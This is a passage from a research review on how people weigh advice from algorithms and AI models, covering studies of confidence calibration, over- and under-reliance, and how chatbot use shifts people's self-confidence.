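Early studies of advice from algorithms seemed to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had people choose between their own forecast and an algorithm's. According to Love and colleagues, the same mistake reduced people's trust more when the algorithm made it than when a human did. This reluctance to use algorithms is called algorithm aversion. By contrast, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person, which is called algorithm appreciation.

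The two results are compatible, partly because the experiments measured different things. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a person's 0.3 values the algorithm's advice more, but may still choose her own forecast if she has to pick between it and the algorithm's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that the same mistake reduced people's confidence in an algorithm more than in a person.

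Later studies found several conditions that make people more or less willing to use an algorithm:

- **Visible mistakes.** *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it is still better than human judgement. They may have expected too much of it at first, or doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.
- **The type of task.** *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites research in which people's reactions depended on whether a task was objective or subjective, and on whether the algorithm's decision was in their favour. Subjective tasks tend to increase aversion.
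- **The stakes.** According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), ethical concerns make aversion stronger when the advice affects high-risk decisions.
- **Expertise.** *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. Some of this may be justified, since an expert has less to gain from advice.

An algorithm that people expect to be nearly perfect is much like the confident witness, because one visible error contradicts the expectation. Most of these findings were published before chatbots were widely used, so people's starting expectations may have changed since.

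### Seven artificial advisers

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how people use an adviser's accuracy and confidence. Its 89 participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought the dots were moving, and gave the probability that their answer was close enough to count as right. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction.

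Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. Zonca and colleagues built the advisers from the participant's own record, so that one matched the participant in every respect and each of the others differed in one. They also used a Bayesian model to calculate the best final answer on each trial, which was the most probable direction given both answers, both confidence ratings and past feedback about the participant and the adviser.

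The table shows how much more accurate participants would have been if they had matched this benchmark.

| Adviser | Accuracy left unused, Experiment 1 | Accuracy left unused, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate than the participant | 12 points | 10 points |
| Highly sensitive (confidence and correctness correlated at about 0.7) | 8 points | 6 points |
| Same as the participant | 4 points | 4 points |
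| Average confidence 20 points lower | 4 points | No significant gap |
| Average confidence 20 points higher | 3 points (not significant) | No significant gap |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 point (not significant) | No significant gap |
| Insensitive (no correlation) | None | No significant gap |

In Experiment 1, with 46 participants, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. The weight of advice averaged 0.36, although the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, which would justify a weight of about 0.5. With the most accurate adviser, participants improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying the adviser every time. Their result was 12 points below the benchmark, so copying would have closed only about half of that gap.

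These losses may be somewhat overstated. Zonca and colleagues trained the benchmark on thousands of simulated agents made by the same program as the advisers, which gave it information participants lacked about how such agents behave. The benchmark also doesn't account for the mental effort of combining so much information. Li and Steyvers' participants came closer to their ideal, but they had longer to learn about a single model.

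### The wrong use of confidence

Participants gave more weight to better advisers, but not nearly enough. Based on the slopes in Zonca and colleagues' regressions, an adviser 20 points more accurate gained only about 0.06 in weight, compared with a benchmark increase of about 0.17. An adviser whose average confidence was 20 points higher gained about the same 0.06, even if it was no more accurate.

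Participants partly corrected for an adviser's habitual confidence. If they had taken its stated confidence at face value, the extra 20 points would have increased the weight they gave its advice by about 0.10. Their correction removed slightly less than half of that increase.

Participants gave too much weight to an adviser's average confidence and made too little use of how that confidence changed from trial to trial. They moved further towards the adviser when its confidence was higher than usual, but not as far as they should have. They used changes in their own confidence almost as fully as the benchmark did. Their shortfall in using changes in the adviser's confidence was more than seven times as large.

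Misjudging who was better does not fully explain these errors. After each set of trials, participants estimated how often they and the adviser had been right. On average, they overestimated both by about 10 points and rated themselves and the adviser as almost equally accurate. They recognised that the most accurate adviser was better than they were, yet still gave it a weight below 0.5. They were much worse at judging sensitivity, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish the highly sensitive adviser from the insensitive one.

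Experiment 2 removed this uncertainty by showing 43 new participants their own and the adviser's accuracy and average confidence before each set of trials. They also saw a graph of how well each party's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Zonca and colleagues explained how to read the graph but not how to use it when weighing advice. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, much as before, and the average weight was 0.35. Participants responded slightly better when the adviser was more confident than they were, but overall they came no closer to the benchmark.

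People still favoured their own answers after being told that the adviser was 20 points more accurate, which counts against belief in one's own superiority as a full explanation for discounting advice. Access to one's own reasons also seems less important here, because a half-second glimpse of moving dots gives people little to reason about. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people start by preferring their own judgement and then struggle to apply their general knowledge of the adviser to a particular case.

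Participants in the experiments had the advantage of learning the right answer after every trial. (Whether such feedback can teach people to correct for a model's miscalibration is a separate question.) But the advisers gave no reasons for their answers. A person who can read a doctor's or a chatbot's argument has more information to judge by, although a persuasive argument can also be wrong.

### Who uses advice well

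Participants were overconfident. In Experiment 1, their confidence averaged 69% and their accuracy 46%, a gap of 23 points. In Experiment 2, where they saw their own record, the gap was 16 points. More overconfident participants were further from the benchmark. They gave advice less weight overall and responded less to the adviser's accuracy and to changes in its confidence.

People with higher metacognitive sensitivity came closer to the benchmark. The benchmark already allowed for how informative each person's confidence was, so better information alone does not explain this link. The link also held when Zonca and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, and when they used a measure of metacognitive efficiency instead. The link with overconfidence is harder to interpret, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy and may partly reflect low skill.

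Zonca and colleagues describe a possible "triple burden", in which people who are less accurate also judge their own answers less well and make poorer use of advice. If so, those who most need a good adviser may benefit least from one. In Yaniv's studies, by contrast, the less knowledgeable students took more advice and, in the second study, gained more from it. The advice also differed in quality. Yaniv's weaker students received advice that was better on average than their own guesses, while most of Zonca and colleagues' advisers were only as accurate as the participant they were built to match.

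The size of the disadvantage is also uncertain. The third of participants who were furthest from the benchmark gained at most 2 points from most advisers, while the third who were closest to it gained 13 points on average. But Zonca and colleagues used the same trials to sort people and to measure their gains, which probably exaggerates the difference.

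## What happens to decisions when the model's confidence, the person's, or both are wrong?

People give more weight to an adviser who seems more confident, even if that adviser is no more accurate, so a model that misstates its confidence should lead to worse decisions. In experiments, people do accept more wrong answers from an overconfident model and reject more right ones from an underconfident model. The evidence is weaker on what happens when the person's confidence is wrong too, largely because the usual measures don't separate miscalibration from ordinary mistakes.

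### Logic puzzles with misleading labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), compared with an average of about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

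Fregosi and colleagues call advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The advice was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven. On the other five, it was labeled medium confidence.

| | Calibrated advice | Miscalibrated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
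| Odds ratio: losing a right answer after wrong advice, against keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds ratio: staying wrong despite right advice, against correcting the answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the mistake was more common than the good response. So most people whose first answer was wrong stayed wrong when the right advice came with low confidence, but corrected themselves when it came with high confidence.

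The simplest explanation is that people followed the labels. Under these definitions, wrong advice is miscalibrated exactly when its confidence label is high, so the second row only compares wrong advice labelled high with wrong advice labelled low, and the third row does the same for right advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may also have sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But people can often recognise the solution to a puzzle once they see it, and that alone could produce such a small difference.

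The 18-point gap is probably close to an upper limit. High confidence always meant a right answer on the calibrated puzzles and a wrong answer on the miscalibrated ones. Sensitivity, measured by AUC, was therefore 1 on the calibrated set and 0 on the miscalibrated set, and few real models are as misleading as the miscalibrated set. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

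### Models that are ten points off

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) made a more realistic comparison by raising or lowering a model's confidence across all its answers. They asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task on which people working alone were right about 65% of the time. Each participant answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third, with individual scores within 15 points of the average. Participants practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more, without learning the right answers.

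In a second experiment with 126 new people, Li and colleagues used the practice round to tell participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also showed participants the right answer after each photo, and reported their own and the AI's accuracy at the end.

| Experiment | AI's average confidence | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
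|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 1 (no help) | 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 1 (no help) | 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 2 (with help) | 60% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 2 (with help) | 70% | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 2 (with help) | 80% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Adoption is switching to the AI's answer, misuse is switching to it when it is wrong, and disuse is failing to switch to it when it is right. The disuse rates look high partly because they seem to include cases where the participant already had the right answer. If people's first answers were also right 65% of the time on these photos, those who started out wrong rejected correct advice about a quarter of the time with the calibrated AI and about half the time with the underconfident one.

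In the first experiment, participants' accuracy rose by about 12 points with the calibrated AI, but only about 7 when the AI's confidence was off by ten points. People working alone were 65% accurate, so their final accuracy was about 77% with the calibrated AI and 72% with either miscalibrated one. All three groups beat the AI's own 70%, but only the group with the calibrated AI did so by much.

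The overconfident AI raised misuse by 13 points but left disuse unchanged, while the underconfident AI raised disuse by 10 points but left misuse almost unchanged. This pattern is odd, because if people simply trusted a more confident AI more, they should have accepted more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Li and colleagues fixed the average and range of the confidence scores. If the scores also differed between groups in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, that difference in sensitivity, rather than the ten-point shift, could have caused some of the damage.

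Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the miscalibration, and most thought the AI's confidence was about right. The miscalibration was hard to detect because, without feedback, participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own.

### Telling people about the problem

The help in the second experiment raised the share of participants who recognised the miscalibration to about three-quarters, but it did not improve their decisions. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than those in the first experiment (32% against 41%), but they also rejected right advice more often (80% against 73%), and their gain in accuracy was about the same. With the underconfident AI, none of the four measures changed significantly.

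Participants were right to stop trusting the confidence scores, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second, and trust in the underconfident AI's was 5.0 in the first and 4.4 in the second.

One possible cause is the wording of the warning. The overconfident group read an example of an AI that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who took 20 points off an average confidence of 80% would arrive at 60%, low enough for her to prefer her own judgement. But the wording can't fully explain the result, because the underconfident group trusted the AI less after reading about one that is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. That example should have made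 them trust it more.

Seeing the AI make mistakes is not a good explanation either. The calibrated group also saw the right answers during practice, from an AI that was equally accurate, and its trust did not drop significantly. The likeliest explanation is that people treat miscalibration in either direction as a sign of poor quality. Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may come across as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. (The comparison between the two experiments is less secure than those within each one, because Li and colleagues recruited the participants separately.)

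People can do better than this with more practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned over repeated interactions to predict from an AI's confidence whether its answer was right, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they had no answers of their own, and predicting whether an AI is right is easier than deciding whether to give up one's own view.

### When people are too sure of themselves

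People who are more confident in their first answer are less likely to switch to the model's. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that when the AI's answer conflicted with the person's own, each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting it. For someone who would otherwise switch half the time, that means a 37% chance of switching with one extra point of confidence and a 25% chance with two.

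Turning down advice when confident is sensible if people are more confident when they are right. If they are overconfident, they will turn down advice they need. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely on AI.

In the first of three studies in *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined people's confidence and the model's together. The 94 participants read 20 profiles, with details such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each profile, they rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw a model's prediction and made a final choice. The model was right on 15 of the 20. The 50 participants who also saw the model's confidence under-relied on the model more and over-relied on it less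 than the other 44, and were no more accurate.

Ma and colleagues then sorted the cases in which person and model disagreed into four groups, by whether each party's confidence was *matched* or *mismatched*. Confidence was matched if it was high and the answer was right, or low and the answer was wrong. Final answers were wrong more often in each of the two groups where the person's confidence was mismatched than in the group where both parties' confidence was matched. When cases with matched and mismatched model confidence were pooled, people also made more errors if their own confidence was mismatched. Ma and colleagues conclude that bringing people's self-confidence into line with their accuracy could reduce inappropriate reliance.

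### Why a mismatch is not miscalibration

The conclusion may be true, but the four cells can't support it. When a perfectly calibrated person says she is 70% confident, she is still wrong 30% of the time, and her confidence in those cases doesn't need correcting.

Ma and colleagues chose the profiles in this study so that the model's confidence would be well calibrated. The model averaged 60% confidence on ten profiles and got six right, and it averaged 90% on the other ten and got nine right. Under the matching rule, however, its six hesitant right answers and one confident wrong answer are all mismatched. That makes 7 cases out of 20, as many as Fregosi and colleagues deliberately built into their puzzles.

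The cells would rank in the same order even if both the person and the model were well calibrated. Suppose each gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60%, is right at exactly those rates, and makes errors independently of the other. When they disagree, the person chooses the more confident answer, or tosses a coin if both are equally confident. No other policy would do better with these figures. The table shows how often the final answer is wrong.

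| | Model matched | Model mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Person matched | 0% (48% of disagreements) | 50% (22% of disagreements) |
| Person mismatched | 50% (22% of disagreements) | 100% (8% of disagreements) |

Following the surer party always works in the top left cell, where whoever is right is sure and whoever is wrong is unsure. The same policy always fails in the bottom right cell, where this is reversed. The person there is unlucky rather than at fault. Ma and colleagues write that good decisions are extremely hard when both parties are mismatched, which is true because of how the cell is defined.

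### Correlations that share an ingredient

Ma and colleagues also calculated each participant's expected calibration error, a measure of miscalibration. It correlated at 0.40 with under-reliance and at 0.34 with over-reliance, so worse-calibrated people seemed to make both kinds of mistake more often.

But a person's accuracy before seeing any advice affects both sides of these correlations. Ma and colleagues define over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final answer was wrong, and under-reliance as the share of cases with right advice in which the final answer was wrong. Neither measure accounts for whether the person changed her mind.

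Suppose two participants, Nadia and Felix, always state 80% confidence and never change an answer. Nadia gets 16 of the 20 profiles right and Felix gets 12.

| | Nadia | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 20 points |
| Wrong on the 15 cases with right advice (under-reliance) | 3 (20%) | 6 (40%) |
| Wrong on the 5 cases with wrong advice (over-reliance) | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |

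Felix has the higher ECE and scores worse on both measures of reliance, although he and Nadia treat advice in exactly the same way. He gets 40% for over-reliance even though he always ignored the model. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Felix and Nadia are equally bad at that, but Nadia scores much better on these measures.

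Luck makes the problem worse, because 20 answers are too few for a stable ECE. If a perfectly calibrated person spread 20 answers evenly over five confidence bins, chance alone would give her an average ECE of about 16 points. A participant who happens to do badly on her initial answers will tend to look worse calibrated and will also start more cases with a wrong answer. The quartile plots behind the Dunning-Kruger pattern have a similar flaw, because they use the same test score to group people and to measure the error in their self-estimates.

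Some of the correlation may still be real. Zonca and colleagues also found that more overconfident people used advice less well, and He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's result is consistent with this. A fairer test would measure calibration on one set of cases and reliance on another, and would compare people whose first answers were equally accurate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance measures depend on initial accuracy. In a later study, they added a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. Calibrating people's self-confidence did not significantly improve this accuracy.

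### A quiz with two AI teammates

Most of these experiments used simulated advisers and people with no special skill at the task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer.

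The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. Even someone who always knew whether to pick the team's first answer or the AI's would have been right only 78% of the time.

The AI systems' confidence scores contributed little to this success. Gor and colleagues report that when the humans and the AI disagreed, relying on the model's confidence identified the right answer little more often than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Different people had built the systems, so a higher score from one did not necessarily mean its answer was more likely to be right. Recalibrating each system against its own past accuracy could fix part of this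 problem.

The evidence on this point is thin, however, because teams seldom chose an answer for its confidence score. In one tally they did so about 11 times and were right 6 times. When they relied on their own knowledge of the subject, they were right 91% of the time.

Teams made their most striking errors when one AI teammate backed their wrong answer and the right answer was also available. The table shows how often they then failed to adopt it.

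| Team's confidence in its wrong first answer | Neither AI backed it | One AI backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.7% of 810 cases | 30% of 10 cases |
| Confident | 8.3% of 157 cases | 81% of 21 cases |

Overall, teams kept a wrong answer in 20 of the 31 cases (64.5%) in which an AI had backed it. Confidence and AI support were each associated with more under-reliance, and the two together with far more than either alone. Teams also gave up correct answers more often when neither AI agreed with them, in 13% of 62 cases, compared with 0.5% of the 604 cases in which at least one AI agreed.

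Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias. That may be too harsh, because the 31 cases look like mistakes only in hindsight. Trivia questions have many possible wrong answers, so two parties who independently reach the same answer are usually right. Sticking with an answer that one AI teammate backed was a good policy even though it failed on a few questions, since the published counts imply that when the two AI teammates disagreed and one backed the team, the team was right at least five times for every time it missed a correct answer that was on offer.

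Those questions may have been misleading. Koriat's pairs were confidently wrong together on items that mislead most people, and a trivia question that misleads a team could easily mislead a language model trained on similar facts. In that case, the confidence and the false support would have the same cause. Gor and colleagues observed real games and did not vary confidence or agreement at random, so their data can't separate these explanations. Their counts also need some caution because they list 998 opportunities for under-reliance and 666 for over-reliance, which together exceed the study's 1,440 decisions.

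### Confident wrong advice at work

Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, provide a larger but not cleaner dataset on wrong advice. They gave 780 employees in Türkiye 24 short workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier or planning stock. For each problem, participants made a first decision, evaluated an AI's recommendation, made a final decision and rated their confidence in it. The recommendation was wrong in 12 of the 24.

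| AI's recommendation | Accuracy | Participants' confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 63% | 11 points |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 45% | 56% | 11 points |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 40% | 63% | 22 points |

After confident but wrong advice, people were as sure of their decisions as they were after correct advice, but much less accurate. One would expect this if users adopted an AI's unwarranted confidence.

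These figures are only descriptive. Each problem came with a fixed recommendation and a fixed level of confidence, so the problems with confident wrong advice may have been harder. Accuracy on single problems ranged from 18% to 82%, and a 5-point difference between two small sets of problems could easily arise by chance. In the main statistical model, the extra harm from confidence in wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Mizrak and colleagues also expected better performers to resist confident wrong advice better than others did, but found no evidence of this.

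### Do the errors add up and cancel?

If people combine their own judgment with the model's by adding log-odds, and both are overconfident, their errors should add up when they agree and partly cancel when they disagree. The prediction for agreements concerns how sure people end up, while the one for disagreements concerns whose answer they choose. Testing both requires knowing whether the person and the model are each over- or underconfident, and how confident people are in the final decision, separately for agreements and disagreements.

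No experiment described here meets all these conditions, although some could test part of the prediction:

- Mizrak and colleagues recorded first decisions, final decisions and final confidence, so their data could show whether people become too sure when an AI agrees with them. The published figures combine agreements and disagreements.
- Fregosi and colleagues also recorded confidence before and after the advice, but on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "totally" confident, which can't be compared directly with accuracy.
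- Ma and colleagues measured both parties' confidence in percentages, which suits the second half of the prediction. But their model was always well calibrated, and ECE doesn't show which participants were overconfident and which underconfident.
- In the quiz, under-reliance was highest when a confident team had an AI on its side, which loosely fits the first half. Gor and colleagues had no percentage for the teams' confidence, and the errors may have had a common cause.

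Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether the two errors cancel, because they shifted the model's confidence in both directions. If their participants were also about ten points overconfident and always followed whoever was surer, the overconfident AI should have produced the best decisions, because its inflated confidence would have offset theirs. But the calibrated AI did better in both experiments. Either the participants were less overconfident than that, or they did not simply follow the surer party. The second explanation seems likelier, given how people usually weigh advice. Li and colleagues asked about general self-confidence but not about confidence in each answer, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

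However, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI seem more confident than it should be can sometimes improve people's accuracy (cited by Fregosi and colleagues). The extra confidence may offset people's tendency to give good advice too little weight. It would make decisions worse for anyone who already gave the advice enough weight.

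## How does using a model change people's confidence in themselves?

Working with a model changes how confident people are, although the rules for combining two judgements assume that the person and the model each bring their own confidence. In one experiment, people's confidence moved towards the figures the model displayed, and most of that change remained after the model was removed. In other experiments, people who could consult a chatbot felt more confident than people who couldn't, even when the chatbot made them less accurate.

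### Drifting towards the model's figure

When two people make decisions together, their confidence levels tend to converge, which psychologists call confidence alignment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also happens between people and a model. In the study, 270 US residents read 120 profiles and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They did the first 40 alone, the next 40 with a model and the last 40 alone again. The model was right on 32 of its 40 profiles (80%) and its confidence averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated. The participants' own answers were right 64% of the time.

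In the middle stage, participants still gave their own answer and confidence for each profile before they saw the model's. Any change in that confidence must therefore carry over from earlier profiles rather than come from the model's opinion of the current one.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the model's confidence of 80%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when participants worked with the model. In the last stage, without the model, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start, so about 70% of the shift remained. Confidence shifted less among the half of participants who learned after every answer whether it was right.

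| | Change in the gap while working with the model | Change in the gap after the model had gone |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| Feedback after every answer | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) |

Feedback probably helped because it showed people they were right much less than 80% of the time, which gave them a reason not to raise their confidence to the model's level.

The drift in people's self-confidence did not differ significantly with the model's role. The model advised a third of the participants. For another third, a program chose between the participant's answer and the model's, taking whichever came with more confidence. The rest only watched the model decide, and their self-confidence drifted too.

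Li and colleagues suggest that people imitate the model, as they imitate each other. More sensible explanations are also possible. Someone who has never rated her confidence numerically may learn how to use the scale from the model's figures. Someone who gets no feedback may also notice that the model usually agrees with her and conclude that she is doing well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

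A more serious weakness is that no group worked through all three stages without a model, and no group saw a model that displayed a different confidence level, such as 60%. Most participants started below 80%, so the gap would also close if practice alone made people more confident. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above 80% became less confident, but regression to the mean would bring some of them down anyway. The effect of feedback is consistent with confidence alignment, but a test with models of different confidence levels would be much more convincing.

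Whether the drift harms calibration depends on how confident and how accurate a person is to begin with. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the model, so moving towards the model's 80% took them further from their true accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the model, so moving towards it improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident, and a small increase in confidence improved their calibration too. The correlation between confidence and accuracy across participants also fell, from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third, but Li and colleagues don't report testing whether this drop could be due to chance.

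### Higher scores and higher estimates

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence changed while their own accuracy stayed the same. When people can use the model's answers, their accuracy changes too. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. They averaged 13.0 right answers, compared with 9.5 for the 3,543 people who had attempted the same problems unaided in Jansen and colleagues' study. On average, the ChatGPT users believed they had got 16.5 right.

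A second study, with 452 participants, promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates and included its own group without ChatGPT.

| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence when right | 82% | 86% | 78% |
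| Average confidence when wrong | 77% | 83% | 73% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Fernandes and colleagues stress that AI users overestimated their scores by about four points, but in the second study people without AI overestimated theirs by about as much. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and self-estimates by 3.5, so the overestimate barely changed. In the first study, the general tendency to overestimate looked about twice as strong with ChatGPT, but the comparison group came from a different experiment, and the second study didn't reproduce the difference.

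The estimates may also say more about ChatGPT than about the participants. After the first study, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems. Over 100 runs it averaged 13.7. So they overrated ChatGPT by about four points, and someone who mostly copies its answers will overrate her own score by about as much. (The reported spread of these guesses is too large for a 20-point scale, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers, but the two quartiles with plausible spreads averaged 17.7 and 18.0.)

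By their own descriptions, 59% of participants relied heavily on the chatbot, typically pasting in the problem and accepting the reply. In Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, co-author Robin Welsch says participants usually had just one exchange per problem. The logs contain 11,944 prompts, an average of 2.4 per problem, so a minority must have sent many more.

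People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The AI literacy scores were self-ratings, which helps explain this link, since someone inclined to rate herself highly will claim both more knowledge of AI and more right answers. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, had weaker links with overestimation. Across the two studies, only one of those four correlations was significant.

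### Did the Dunning-Kruger pattern vanish?

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT, but the pattern is still visible in the ordinary quartile figures from their first study.

| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
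| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Top | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest group overestimated themselves significantly more than the top group. The groups are very uneven because the scores bunched together. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, just above ChatGPT's average, and nobody scored higher than 16. One would expect this pattern if nearly everyone relied on the same model and repeated its mistakes.

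When scores are bunched together, the difference in overestimation between low and high scorers shrinks, even if people know themselves no better. In the table, people's estimates rise by only about 0.45 points for each extra point scored, so overestimation falls by 0.55 points. The lowest and top groups' scores are 5.2 points apart, so their overestimation differs by 2.8 points. If unaided people had the same limited insight but the groups' scores were 9 points apart, the difference would be about 5 points.

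The claim that the pattern vanished rests on a computational model, which avoids this problem in principle. It gives each participant a skill θ and assumes

share of answers right = Φ(θ)

share she believes are right = Φ((θ + b)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns skill into a proportion between 0 and 1. The bias b is the group's overall tendency to overestimate. Fernandes and colleagues call σ "metacognitive noise", but in the formula it sets how steeply self-estimates rise with skill. At σ = 1 they rise at the same rate as skill, and at higher values they rise more slowly. Fernandes and colleagues count a Dunning-Kruger effect as present only if b > 0 and σ > 1.

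| | σ without ChatGPT (95% interval) | σ with ChatGPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1.78 (1.69–1.88) | 1.01 (0.84–1.19) |
| Study 2 | 1.53 (1.18–1.96) | 1.13 (0.93–1.36) |

A narrower spread of scores doesn't by itself change how steeply estimates rise, so this is a fairer test than the quartile plot. It also addresses part of the regression critique, because it allows for luck in the score. But it treats the 20 problems as independent draws, each with the same chance of success. That assumption fails badly when people copy a model that reliably gets certain problems right and others wrong. If every participant had a 65% chance on each problem, about 11 of the 246 should have scored 17 or more, and none did. The formula also has no term for personal optimism or guesswork. It lets the estimates of two equally skilled people differ only as much as chance on 20 draws allows, so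 the program has to fit any further variation by adjusting skill or σ.

The computational model can't show that ChatGPT evened out people's self-insight. Metacognitive sensitivity, a more direct measure, was practically the same in the second study's two groups. Even with ChatGPT, people's estimates correlated with their scores at only 0.32 and 0.34. The pattern more likely weakened because people's scores varied less. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have left people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* interprets such results as a decoupling of performance from self-assessment, but the second study gives little sign that the two were more closely linked without AI.

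### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

ChatGPT helped most of those participants. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), the language model's advice was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult the model, Step 3.5 Flash.

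In the first two experiments, AI access cut "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know": without AI → with AI | Correct: without AI → with AI |
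|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 (reminders of the payment) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3 (reminders of the payment) | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 (advice appeared unasked) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4 (advice appeared unasked) | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question. Without payment, people working alone averaged 30% confidence and got 28% of the questions right, which is close to perfect calibration on average. People with AI access averaged 76% confidence but got 10% right.

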